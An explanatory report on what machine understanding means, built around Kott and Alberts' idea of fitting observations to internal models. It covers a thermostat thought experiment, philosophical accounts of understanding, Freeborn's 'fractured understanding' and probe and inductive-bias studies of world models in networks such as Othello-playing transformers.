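# Machine understanding as fitting observations to internal models, and when a new model is needed

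## The question and the terms it uses

Robots and software agents have to work out what is going on around them before they can act sensibly. Researchers often describe this ability in terms of internal models. An internal model is a structure inside the machine that represents part of the world, and the machine can use it to predict or explain that part. On this view, the machine understands its situation when its observations agree with the model. Engineers like this idea because they can measure agreement. But matching observations to existing models doesn't help when a situation is unlike anything those models cover.

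Kott and Alberts (2017), in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, stated the idea and its limit in two sentences. Alexander Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and David Alberts was a senior fellow at a defence research institute. Their "intelligent things" are robots and software agents with some autonomy, and their article is about how to command a military force in which such things make decisions alongside people. Part of command is sensemaking, which means gathering information and building it into a story of the situation that can guide a response. They divide this into obtaining relevant data, understanding the situation, predicting, and deciding.

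They ask what understanding could mean for a machine. They answer that it probably "involves the alignment of available data with models" in the machine's "brain", so that those models can explain what the machine observes. If so, they say, machine understanding will succeed to the extent that "a drastically novel model of reality is not required".

This is a guess, as the word "probably" indicates, and Kott and Alberts report no experiment and offer no separate defence of it. "Involves" is also loose, since it could mean that alignment is the whole of understanding or only one ingredient. The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the two sentences, that the machine can use only the models it already has. Kott and Alberts come close to stating this premise elsewhere in the article, where they write that intelligent things rely largely on pre-existing models and algorithms, with a degree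 of learning. A machine that could build a drastically new model for itself would not face this limit, even if understanding were exactly what they suggest.

The first question is whether understanding is nothing more than agreement between observations and models. The second is when a system's existing models stop being enough. Someone who prefers a rival definition of understanding can answer no to the first question but must still answer the second, because a system with the wrong models can do damage under any definition, as accidents with automated vehicles have shown.

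The article's notion of human understanding comes from an earlier book, *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006), which describes understanding as, among other things, the ability to explain the causes of something observable. People say they understand a result when it seems reasonable to them, and say they do not when it is unexpected or has no logical explanation. Alberts and Hayes add that a person's understanding may be incorrect. They also distinguish understanding from prediction, which requires knowing the values of the variables that determine the outcome and how those variables are related. Kott and Alberts repeat the points about unexpected results and error just before they turn to machines, and the point about prediction just after.

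### A small-scale model in the head

The idea that thinking uses internal models is much older than either text. The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) set it out in *The Nature of Explanation*, where he starts from the power of thought to predict events. An engineer can work out that a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge and sending a train across. Craik breaks this into three steps. The engineer translates the outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those to further symbols, and translates the result back into the world, by building the bridge or by recognising that a prediction has come true.

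Machines of Craik's day could already do something similar. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of different frequencies into a motion that closely followed the rise and fall of the tide at a given place. Although it looked nothing like the sea, Craik called it a model because it had a similar "relation-structure" to the tide, meaning that it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered at the moment. He hypothesized that nervous systems also model things this way. An organism that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to future situations before they arise.

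Craik warned that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. It will either have properties the real process lacks or lack properties the real process has. On this view, every internal model has limits, and a system's success depends partly on whether its work stays within them.

A "world model," the current term for a close relative of Craik's idea, is an internal model that tracks the states of things and the rules by which those states change. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the large AI laboratories' current interest to Craik and reports that researchers still disagree about what such a model should represent, in how much detail, whether it is innate or learned, and how to detect one.

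### One cold room

Suppose that someone has left a window open on a winter evening, and that the room contains a thermostat and a person.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used the thermostat as the simplest case of a machine to which one could ascribe beliefs, partly to provoke people who thought doing so was sloppy. The thermostat observes only the temperature, and McCarthy allowed it three possible beliefs: the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. Those three conditions are the thermostat's vocabulary, meaning the kinds of things, properties and relations that its model can represent (some authors say "ontology"). The vocabulary doesn't include an open window, so when one makes the room cold, the thermostat fits the reading to "too cold" and keeps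 calling for heat while the heat escapes through the window.

The person feels a draught, hears the street, sees the curtain move and concludes that the window is open. That conclusion is an explanation, because it names a cause that would produce these observations. It also yields a prediction, a statement about future observations: if the window is shut, the room will warm up. To predict how warm it will be by nine o'clock, the person would also need to know the outside temperature and the heater's power. Alberts and Hayes had this gap between understanding and prediction in mind. From here on, this report uses "fit" for what Kott and Alberts call alignment, which is how well a model predicts or explains the observations.

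People's models are not always better than the machine's. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people about their heating and found two theories of the thermostat. Some people hold a feedback theory, in which the thermostat switches the heat on and off around a set temperature. Others think it works like a valve, with a higher setting making the heat come faster. The valve theory contradicts engineering knowledge, yet Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held it. Kempton also notes that such theories can be useful even when wrong.

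McCarthy's own house shows the limits of a narrow vocabulary. The upstairs became too hot because a valve had stuck and the controller could not shut off the hot water. The household wondered which thermostat had made a mistake, but neither had. The system had no way to represent an action that fails. To deal with the heat, the household turned everything off until the whole house had cooled. McCarthy points out that the system was physically capable of doing the same, but had neither the knowledge nor the will.

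### Four responses to a surprise

A slightly better controller makes the next distinction easier to see. Alberts and Hayes use room heating as their own worked example, and write the temperature at one moment as the temperature a moment earlier plus whatever the room has gained or lost in between. A simple version, taken hour by hour, is:

new temperature = old temperature + heating − leak rate × (inside − outside)

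Suppose, using invented figures, that the heater adds 3 degrees an hour, the leak rate is 0.1, and the temperature is 16 degrees inside and 6 outside. The controller predicts that the inside temperature in an hour will be 16 + 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 18 degrees. But the window is open, and an hour later the thermometer shows 14. The controller can respond to this mismatch in four ways.

The controller can revise its estimate of the current state and leave the model alone. A failed heater would not explain the reading of 14 degrees, because the room would still be at 15. Colder weather would explain it only if the temperature outside were minus 34. The thermometer might also be faulty. In ordinary life, revising an estimate of the current state is enough to explain most surprises. Someone who expected dry weather and sees rain doesn't need a new theory of weather.

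The controller can reset the model's numbers. Changing the leak rate from 0.1 to 0.5 gives exactly 14 degrees, a perfect fit. But after somebody shuts the window, the controller predicts 13 degrees for the following hour and the room reaches 16.2. Resetting a number is still the right response when that number was wrong. For instance, a draughty attic differs from a basement, and the thermostat maker tado° sells a system whose open-window detection learns the characteristics of each room.

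The controller can change the model's structure, meaning how its quantities depend on one another. If the controller has a clock and the household airs the room every evening at eight, it could make the leak rate depend on the hour, high from eight to nine and low otherwise. A single fixed leak rate could not reproduce that pattern. But the revised model still uses only things the controller could already represent, including the time, so it will wrongly predict a high leak rate at eight when the family is out and nobody airs the room.

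The controller can instead extend its vocabulary by adding a window, which may be open or shut. This one new item accounts for the fast cooling at any hour, and also for the draught and the street noise if the controller has sensors for them. It also stands for something that a person or a motor can close.

Changing the structure and extending the vocabulary both produce a new model, meaning one that a system cannot reach by adjusting the numbers in the models it has. The other two responses stay within the available models, which are all the models the system can currently consider.

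Technical work makes similar distinctions. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) writes about active inference, a framework that treats perception, learning and planning as one computation on a probabilistic model. He deals separately with estimating states, learning a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and selecting its structure. For a ball in flight, selecting the structure includes deciding whether the model of its motion should be linear or nonlinear, and whether it should include a hidden variable for wind. The first choice concerns how known quantities relate, while the second concerns whether to add a new item to the model's vocabulary. De Vries puts both under structure, and says that how to fit this kind of selection into his message-passing design remains an open question.

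*Supervised structure learning* (2023) describes a procedure for a restricted class of models, in which everything takes one of a list of separate states. When an observation arrives, the program compares the current model with a version that has one extra component, and scores each by how probable it makes the observation and by a prior preference among models. The extra component may be another state of something already in the model, another path (a way for states to follow one another), or a new factor. In the cold room, adding a "boost" setting to a heater that had only on and off would add a state, while adding the window would add a factor. It is often unclear whether a change is to the model's structure or its vocabulary, but this matters little because either change gives a new model.

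### How new is "drastically" new

Whether a model is new depends on the system. A radiator control from FRITZ!, a brand of home-network equipment, closes its valve when the temperature drops by 1.1 degrees within two minutes, because its designers took such a drop as the sign of an open window. That device already has a model that includes an open window, whereas McCarthy's thermostat would need a new one. The device's model is still limited, because something other than a window could cause the same drop, and Craik had cautioned that a symbol or a machine setting is liable to mislead when it represents two distinct types of thing.

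Novelty also comes in degrees. Alberts and Hayes extend their heating example from thermostats to windows, lights and humidity, then to the occupants' comfort, and finally to occupants running the heating themselves. They add variables and relationships at each step, but maintain each time that the underlying conceptual model of a sensor, a room, an environment and a means of heating and cooling needs no revision. By the definition above, many of those additions already make a new model. Alberts later co-wrote the 2017 passage, so "drastically novel" may well have meant a larger change than adding one variable, though the article never defines the phrase.

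In 1992, the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed a finer scale for changes in scientific concepts. *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) describes the scale as beginning with recognising one more instance of a familiar concept (that blob in the distance is a whale) and adding a rule (whales eat sardines). The next steps are adding new parts, new kinds and new concepts, then merging kinds that people had kept apart, and then moving a whole branch of the classification, as Darwin did when he placed human beings among the animals. The highest step is changing the principle of classification itself, as Darwin did when he switched from grouping organisms by form to grouping them by evolution.

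Thagard held that theories of belief revision, the formal study of how to take in new information consistently, could handle only new instances and new rules. Bozdag and De Benedetto reply with a system that revises networks of concepts directly and reproduces every change on the scale except the switch of principle. Thagard's boundary is slightly higher on the scale than the one in the cold-room example, because a new rule between familiar concepts already alters a model's structure. Adding a window to a heating model is still far below what Darwin did, and a machine that can add the window may be no closer to making the larger changes.

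Anyone judging a real system can first choose what will count as understanding, then look for a model inside the system, ask whether fitting observations to it is enough for understanding, and check how good the fit is. The next steps are recognising that no available model fits, deciding between repair and replacement, and building a model with new concepts. The last step is to test whether machines can do this, in unfamiliar environments and against the record of past scientific revolutions.

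## Choosing what will count as understanding

Two people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it understands. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the entry for that time from a finite table of observed falls. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 g t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION 76%. The formula leaves out air resistance, so it can be less accurate than the table on falls in the table.

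Chen and colleagues then imagine two scientists who accept these figures. Dr Benchmark thinks a good score is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands more deeply. Dr Decode thinks a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how falls come about. Running the test again won't help them, since neither disputes the result. They first have to agree on whether a score is part of understanding or only evidence of it, and anyone judging a real system has to make the same choice before collecting evidence.

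### Who is supposed to understand what

Chen and colleagues, who come from philosophy, psychology and computer science, put every such question in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T a target. Both need to be specified carefully. S could be a whole class of programs, as when people ask whether large language models understand language, or one trained program, as when they ask whether GPT-4 understands English. It could also be that program with access to the internet, or the program and the person coaching it as a single unit. Some products pass each query to one of several models, and an outsider who can't see the switching may have to judge the product as a whole.

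The target matters just as much. "Language" could mean the meanings of words or the grammar of English, and "falling objects" could mean medium-sized things in a vacuum or everything gravity acts on. A program might well understand the narrower target but not the wider one.

The scientists disagreed about the remaining part, the relation between S and T. Chen and colleagues describe two core accounts of it and two requirements that one can add to either. They don't favor any of these.

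### What is inside, or what it can do

On a model-based account, understanding depends on what the system has inside it, such as a representation of how the parts of the target depend on one another. Many philosophers hold a similar view of human understanding, because they treat it as a kind of knowledge, such as knowledge of explanations. Some psychologists identify understanding with mental models or intuitive theories. The philosophers' version needs adjusting for machines, because knowledge normally requires belief and researchers disagree about whether current AI systems have beliefs. AI researchers who search a network for a world model often rely on this type of account.

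Judging understanding by a system's internal properties is attractive because it gives us a reason to expect success on cases nobody has tested. But it is hard to say which properties matter and to detect them reliably. A system may also contain a relevant structure without using it. If brain scans showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person kept misapplying the law, most of us would hesitate to say that the person understood it.

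That example leads some people to an ability-based account, on which understanding consists of what the system can do. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word can be identified with its use, and others extended this to the claim that to understand a word is to be able to use it properly. Philosophers of science have proposed more specific abilities. James Woodward traces talk of "seeing" how things are connected to the ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?", such as what would change, and what would stay the same, if one part of a system were different. Alison Hills also includes such counterfactual questions in her account. Henk de Regt emphasises making predictions and constructing scientific models. His version requires neither subjective awareness nor truth, according to the notes to *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, an episode of the podcast Brain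 Inspired. He and his colleagues have begun working on whether a single benchmark could measure degrees of understanding in both humans and machines.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires truth. The dispute affects EQUATION because its formula is strictly false of anything that falls through air. Some point out that scientists gain understanding from frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents, neither of which exists. Their opponents reply that when such idealisations help, their false parts aren't the reason.

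Ability-based accounts of understanding suit engineers, who already evaluate systems with benchmarks. But a benchmark only samples an ability, so someone still has to judge how far the ability extends. Scores can also mislead, because even top-performing models overfit to popular benchmarks and do worse when the data shift slightly, and a system may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability. In practice, researchers rarely treat a score as the whole of understanding. For instance, they test image classifiers on familiar objects in unusual poses and treat the mistakes as a failure to understand the objects.

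A theory can combine the two accounts. Chen and colleagues cite the example of Daniel Wilkenfeld's theory of understanding as compression, which requires both a suitable representation and the ability to use it.

### Where it came from, and what it feels like

The first optional requirement concerns causal history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. It has never met a second person, also called Alex, who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in the same internal state. Anyone who thinks the program understands only the Alex it talked to is relying on causal history, because its structure and abilities would be the same whichever Alex it had talked to.

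Philosophers have argued about the role of history mostly in connection with language. On one view, a name refers to a person through a chain of use that leads back to that person, so a language model can refer to Napoleon because people suitably connected to Napoleon wrote the text it learned from. Critics reply that reference requires sensory contact with the world or an intention to communicate, and that language models lack both. Chen and colleagues know of no one who has developed the historical requirement into a general account of understanding.

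The other optional requirement is subjective experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word correctly, so the mother must mean that her daughter lacks the experience. The requirement is most plausible for understanding other people, where knowing what grief is like, for example, seems to matter. It is much harder to apply to machines, because there is no accepted way to measure experience. Even in people, the feeling of having understood something is a poor guide to whether they have. And perhaps experience is only how people acquire an adequate model of love, in which case the understanding would be the model that experience produces.

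### How each account ranks LOOK-UP and EQUATION

A judge who defines understanding by ability has to prefer LOOK-UP, by 83 to 76, if only the test score counts, but will prefer EQUATION if performance on new cases counts too. For example, if the table has entries for one second and two seconds but nothing in between, LOOK-UP has no answer for 1.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 1.5², or about 11 metres.

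Woodward's what-if questions show another difference between the programs. If someone changes g to the Moon's value of about 1.6, EQUATION gives 3.2 metres for a two-second fall, while LOOK-UP still returns its figure for Earth, nearly 20. Neither program can predict a fall in thicker air, because EQUATION has no term for air and LOOK-UP's entries, which may include the effect of air, don't record it separately from the effect of gravity.

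A model-based judge prefers EQUATION even if the two programs give identical answers to every question asked, because EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP has only separate pairs of numbers.

Adding a historical requirement makes the ranking less clear. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to actual falling objects and might count as understanding a narrow target, such as those particular falls, though it would be generous to say it understood gravity. Nobody has said where EQUATION came from, but its structure and success suggest that real measurements shaped it somehow. Requiring experience gives no ranking, since nothing in the example suggests that either program feels anything.

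### Five steps towards a claim

Chen and colleagues turn their framework into a procedure:

1. Specify the system, including whether it has tools or human help.
2. Specify the target.
3. Choose an account, say which internal properties or which kinds of performance matter, and decide whether to add history or experience.
4. Check that the evidence is of the right kind for that account and broad enough for the claim, and narrow the system or the target if it isn't.
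5. State whether S understands T.

They also give an example to try it on, in which four scientists debate whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has found that the system's intermediate layers correspond to key features of anxiety, Dr A has excellent benchmark results for it, Dr E knows the history of its training and interactions, and Dr P has a theory about whether it can feel anxious. Unless they agree on a definition of understanding, they will be arguing about different things.

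Suppose, though, that a clinic is deciding whether to let the system screen patients' messages. The system is then the chatbot as the clinic will run it. The target narrows from anxiety in general to signs of anxiety in written messages, and since the clinic wants a tool, an ability-based account is the natural choice. Dr A's evidence is now the most direct, if the benchmark resembles real messages. Dr M's evidence becomes indirect support, and the clinic can leave Dr P's theory aside. If the benchmark consisted of textbook questions, the clinic would have to go back, under the fourth step, and collect better evidence or make a smaller claim. The choice would change with the purpose. Chen and colleagues suggest that a scientist studying a chess program to learn its strategies might favour a model-based account, and that history and experience plausibly matter more in a companion.

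### Definitions close to the fit view

Kott and Alberts' suggestion is mainly a model-based account, because it treats understanding as a relation between observations and models inside the machine. LOOK-UP is a difficult case for this account, because if fit meant only a good score on the available observations, LOOK-UP would fit better than EQUATION and so understand more. Kott and Alberts do say that the models should explain the observations, which a list of past falls doesn't do, but they don't say what a model needs in order to explain something. Other researchers have tried to be more exact.

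In *About Understanding*, Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues (2016) define a phenomenon, Φ, as a set of elements together with the relations among them, including causes and part-whole relations. Inward relations connect the elements of Φ to each other, and outward relations connect them to the rest of the world. In the cold room, the way an open window cools the air is an inward relation, and the family's habit of airing the room at eight is an outward one. The agent has a set of models of the phenomenon, M_Φ. It understands the phenomenon better the more of the elements these models represent (completeness) and the more correctly they represent the relevant ones (accuracy). Understanding is therefore a matter of degree, and an agent can understand how something works without understanding how it relates to anything else.

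Thórisson and colleagues propose four kinds of evidence for understanding, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Prediction is the crudest, because an agent can often predict from correlations alone. Achieving goals takes knowledge of causes, since the agent has to know what will happen if it intervenes. But an agent can sometimes reach a goal through a trick, so explanation is stronger evidence. The strongest is re-creation, which means producing a model detailed enough to reproduce the phenomenon's essential features. Thórisson and colleagues treat these abilities as ways to find out how complete and accurate the agent's models are, not as understanding itself, and a proper assessment needs all four.

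A companion paper by Bieger and Thórisson (2017), *Evaluating Understanding*, shows how to run the tests on a small electronic circuit that adds three binary digits, with time delays between its parts. To test prediction, the examiner reveals the state of some parts at certain times and asks about others, working forwards from causes or backwards from effects. In a goal test, the system might control two of the inputs and only observe the third. It might then have to switch on one output before time 10 while keeping another point in the circuit off throughout. To test explanation, the examiner could ask why an AND gate, which is on only when both its inputs are on, has just switched on. If one input was already on, a good explanation is that the other input came on. To test re-creation, the examiner could ask the system to build an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates.

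Bieger and Thórisson caution that failing a prediction test doesn't prove the model is wrong. If an AND gate's output is off, its inputs could have been in any of three combinations. A system with a perfect model of the gate would still fail a test asking for all three if it couldn't reason backwards or could only give one answer at a time.

Thórisson and colleagues tested their definition on AERA, a program that builds causal models from what it observes. One AERA agent watched for 20 hours as two people held television-style interviews, then took part in interviews with humans for more than 20 minutes. It produced 73 utterances with four minor grammatical errors, and the researchers found no errors in its gestures, turn-taking or use of words like "it" and "that". They regard prediction and goal achievement as clearly demonstrated, but explanation and re-creation, which they rank as the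 two most important tests, as only partly demonstrated.

*Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2020) uses a looser definition, in which understanding a situation means constructing a representation of its objects, their properties and relations, and what results from them. For example, someone who reads that John spread jam on some bread, and that the knife had been dipped in poison, infers that the bread is now dangerous, although neither sentence mentions this. Memory experiments support the idea that people store the situation rather than the wording. People who have heard that two frogs rested beside a log and a fish swam under "it" will later reject a version in which the fish swam under "them". If the frogs were on the log, both versions describe the same scene, and people accept the change.

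McClelland and colleagues stress that such a representation may be incomplete or inaccurate. On their view, which Alberts and Hayes also allowed, a person who has badly misread a situation has still understood it in some way. Thórisson and colleagues would say the same person has little understanding, because they include accuracy in their measure. Anyone deciding whether to trust a system needs this stricter definition.

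### Freeborn's conditions

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn defines understanding in a way that explicitly excludes LOOK-UP. By his definition, a system understands a property of a target to the extent that it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target, the model tracks the property without merely memorising it, bridge principles connect the model's terms to the target, and the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

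A bridge principle is a stable link that makes parts of an internal model correspond to parts of the world. In a thermostat, the thermometer and its wiring provide this link by making an internal setting follow the room's temperature. In a neural network, the links include the steps that turn a scene into input numbers and the rule that turns output numbers into an answer. Freeborn counts them as part of the system only if they run automatically and are fixed when the system goes into use. If an engineer has to reinterpret the outputs afterwards to get the right answer, the success is due to the engineer rather than the system.

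One of Freeborn's examples is a physics student with pen and paper who is studying a sample of unstable barium nuclei. The property of interest is the number of nuclei, N, that have not yet decayed at time t. The student uses the equation

dN/dt = −λN

which states that the sample shrinks at a rate proportional to what is left, with λ as the decay constant. The bridge principles equate t with the time on the laboratory clock, interpret N as the expected number of nuclei, and take λ from a separate measurement of the half-life. The student can now predict the count and also understands something about why it falls as it does. The understanding is partial, since the equation treats a random process as a smooth one and doesn't explain why λ has the value it does.

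Freeborn suggests a robustness test to separate tracking from memorising. The judge changes features of the situation that shouldn't affect the property and checks that the prediction stays roughly the same. A program that predicts falls, for instance, shouldn't change its answer when someone paints the ball. Passing is necessary but not sufficient. LOOK-UP, for example, would pass the paint test because its only input is the time.

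A second test, based on compression, catches it. Let L(D) be the length of the data written out in full, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of whatever remains to be written once the hypothesis is known. The hypothesis compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

LOOK-UP doesn't compress the data, because its hypothesis is the list of data and grows with every new time it covers. EQUATION stays one line long, apart from corrections for air, however many falls it covers. Freeborn doesn't count compression as understanding if it exploits an accident of the training data, as when an image classifier relies on the background of a picture. The more a system compresses the stable regularities of the target, and the more kinds of change its predictions remain accurate under, the more it understands.

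Freeborn calls this notion deliberately thin. It doesn't require knowledge of causes, which Thórisson and colleagues consider essential for achieving goals. Freeborn leaves a causal version for later work, but the omission is serious for a system that will act on the world and not just observe it.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn argues that deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers) often do meet these conditions, but that their understanding is typically "fractured". They learn many locally reliable regularities without organising them under a few general principles.

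One of the paper's experiments shows a network on both sides of that line. Freeborn trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. Of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers, Freeborn used 60% for training and kept the rest for testing. The network soon became almost perfect on the training pairs but stayed poor on the others for a long time. At that stage it had largely memorised its answers, so being right about one pair was no reason to expect it to be right about another. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect.

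Freeborn also split the network's scores into waves of different frequencies and found that a small set of frequencies accounted for most of the scores, as expected if the answer had come to depend only on the sum of the two numbers. The change required weight decay, a training penalty on large internal numbers that favours simple solutions. Earlier work found that without it, such a network goes on memorising indefinitely.

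Freeborn thinks that most training stops short of this kind of unification. A large network can fit its data in many ways, and a patchwork is usually easier to find than a general rule. Once the patchwork makes few errors, training does little to reorganise the network. The result can be fractured in several ways. The network's internal variables may not match the target's natural variables, or may mix several of them. It may rely on regularities that exist only in its training data. A small change in the input can move the network from a region where it is reliable to one where it isn't.

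Another of the paper's examples is arithmetic in language models, for which Freeborn cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues. They found that the models they examined used a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised sums or the general rule. Freeborn also claims that errors increase as the numbers get larger, but bases this on a 2019 study, and language models have changed a great deal since then. Other people's findings generally support the hypothesis better than Freeborn's own worked examples, which mostly end with a network that meets the conditions. Freeborn doesn't claim that fracture is inevitable or peculiar to machines. For example, a physicist catches a ball using a feel for its flight that would probably fail on the Moon, without solving Newton's equations.

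### Does understanding require prediction?

The definitions conflict on whether understanding requires prediction, which matters in practice. Kott and Alberts hold that one can understand something without being able to predict it, and that often the most one can do is identify a few different futures and the signs that one of them is becoming more likely. Freeborn agrees that understanding is more than prediction, but holds that a system doesn't understand a property unless its model supports sufficiently accurate predictions of that property.

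Some of the conflict disappears if the judge supplies the values that a prediction needs. If the person in the cold room can then correctly forecast the temperature at nine o'clock, they lacked only those values. It also helps to name the property being predicted. On Freeborn's definition, the student with the barium sample understands how many nuclei will remain, which they can predict, but not when a particular nucleus will decay, which they can't.

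But the two views lead to different conclusions in some cases. A system might convincingly explain every breakdown in a factory after it happens, yet never predict anything, even with full data. This system could count as understanding the factory under Kott and Alberts' wording but not under Freeborn's. Freeborn's condition is safer here, because a sufficiently flexible model can explain almost anything after the event.

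The choice also affects what people do when a forecast fails. Someone who follows Kott and Alberts may blame missing data and keep installing sensors for a long time, even though the model is wrong. If people apply Freeborn's condition without supplying the values, they may reject a good model of a room because they didn't measure the temperature outside.

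## Looking for a model inside the system

We can tell LOOK-UP from EQUATION by reading the two programs, but we can't read a trained neural network that way because it consists of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers adjusted during training. A network that predicts well might contain a model of its subject, a huge store of remembered cases, or some of each, and we can't tell which from its score on the task.

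Researchers have tried to find out whether a network contains a world model by decoding its internal states, watching how it learns new tasks, and proving mathematically that good enough performance requires a model. These methods look for slightly different things. Decoding mostly finds the states of things, while the mathematical argument is about the rules by which those states change. The methods differ partly because "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the things people call world models.

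### Decoding a board from a network

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small separate program that tries to read one fact from that list. Suppose the fact is whether a certain square of a game board is empty. The researcher runs many games through the network, records the activations x, labels each case, and trains the probe to find weights w and a constant b so that

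w · x + b

is positive when the square is empty and negative when it isn't. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, for example, activations of (3, 1) score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe answers "empty". Activations of (1, 4) score 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so it answers "not empty". If the probe is accurate on games it wasn't trained on, the activations carry the fact in a simple form.

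The best-known use of probes is on a network that plays the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews its history. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network of the same type as GPT-2, an early language model, only on lists of moves from Othello games, without the board or the rules. Such a list doesn't directly show who owns a square, because each move traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network still reliably produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening withheld from its training.

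Li's team then looked for the board. Linear probes made many errors, but more flexible probes, which were small neural networks themselves, reduced the error rate to 1.7%. However, a flexible probe might be working out much of the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. An informed program could find jet streams in the model's output, but few people would say that the model understands them.

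In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to tell "mine" from "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black from white. These probes read nearly every square correctly. The network did represent the board simply, but it represented pieces by whose they were, not by color as the first investigators had assumed. A probe can therefore fail just because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

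A successful probe can mislead too. A pendulum clock runs slightly slow in warm weather, so an observer could decode the temperature from it, but the clock doesn't use the temperature for anything. Similarly, a network's activations may carry a fact that has no effect on its output. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that several different descriptions of the state may be decodable from the same activations, and that a probe can't show which one the network relies on. Probing can even create some of the pattern it finds. Li's team saw a faint, jumbled version of the board's layout when they applied their analysis to random mixtures of the moves instead of the network's activations.

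To show that a network uses a state, researchers change the state and see what happens. Li's team altered the activations so that they represented a black disc as white, and Nanda's team altered them to erase a disc. In both cases the network then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. These results are much better evidence than decoding alone, and they are hard to explain unless the network uses something like a board.

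The network doesn't always use its internal model of the board, however. Nanda's team found that it relied less on this model in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because a cruder rule was good enough by then. Other researchers found narrow rules operating alongside the model, including one that updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 with certain neighbouring squares occupied. Othello is also an easy case, with 64 squares, three possible states for each, and no hidden information.

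### Watching how a network learns something new

The interventions show that the board affects the network's moves, which it was trained to predict. Vafa and colleagues ask whether the network also uses the board when it has to learn something else.

Their method relies on inductive bias, the kind of rule a learning system tends to adopt when several rules fit the data. A few examples always fit more than one rule, so how a system generalises from them depends on its bias. If a network has a model of the board and is given a few facts about some boards, it should generalise according to the state of the board rather than, say, the order of the moves.

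The researcher first states the world model to test for, as a list of states and a function φ that assigns each input to its state. The next step is to invent a task by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1. The researcher then fine-tunes the network, which means training it a little further, on a small set of examples, and records its predictions for other inputs. For their Othello and line-of-positions tests, Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 100 invented tasks of 100 examples each. They didn't score the predictions as right or wrong. They measured which inputs the network treated alike, using two quantities:

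R-IB = E[ 1(m(Xᵢ), m(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m(Xᵢ), m(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ) ]

Here m is the fine-tuned network, and 1(·, ·) equals 1 if two predictions are the same and 0 otherwise. E is the average over pairs of inputs and over tasks. R-IB measures whether the network respects state, which means making the same prediction for inputs that lead to the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes state, which means making different predictions for inputs that lead to different states.

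In a small invented example, a counter starts at position 1 on a line and moves left, moves right or stays. Two of the four inputs below leave the counter at position 2, and the other two leave it at position 3. In the first task, position 2 has the label 1 and position 3 has the label 0. The second task reverses the labels. The table gives a network's predictions.

| Moves | Final position | First task | Second task |
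|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| right, right | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| right, stay, right | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each task has two pairs of inputs with the same final position, which makes four comparisons. The predictions agree in three, so R-IB is 3/4, or 0.75. Each task also has four pairs with different final positions, which makes eight comparisons. The predictions agree in two, so D-IB is 1 − 2/8, also 0.75. The single mistake, on "right, right, left" in the second task, lowers both scores. Both are needed because a network that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. In the real experiments, two states often receive the same random label, and Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

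They tested five kinds of network on a line like this one. With five positions, every network's top-ranked next move was always legal, but the R-IB and D-IB scores varied widely. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 on R-IB and 0.92 on D-IB. A transformer, the design behind current language models, scored 0.48 and 0.68. Scores generally fell as the line got longer.

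The Othello results were worse. The transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with random weights and no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning to predict moves had not made the network better at treating identical boards alike, and had made it worse at telling different boards apart.

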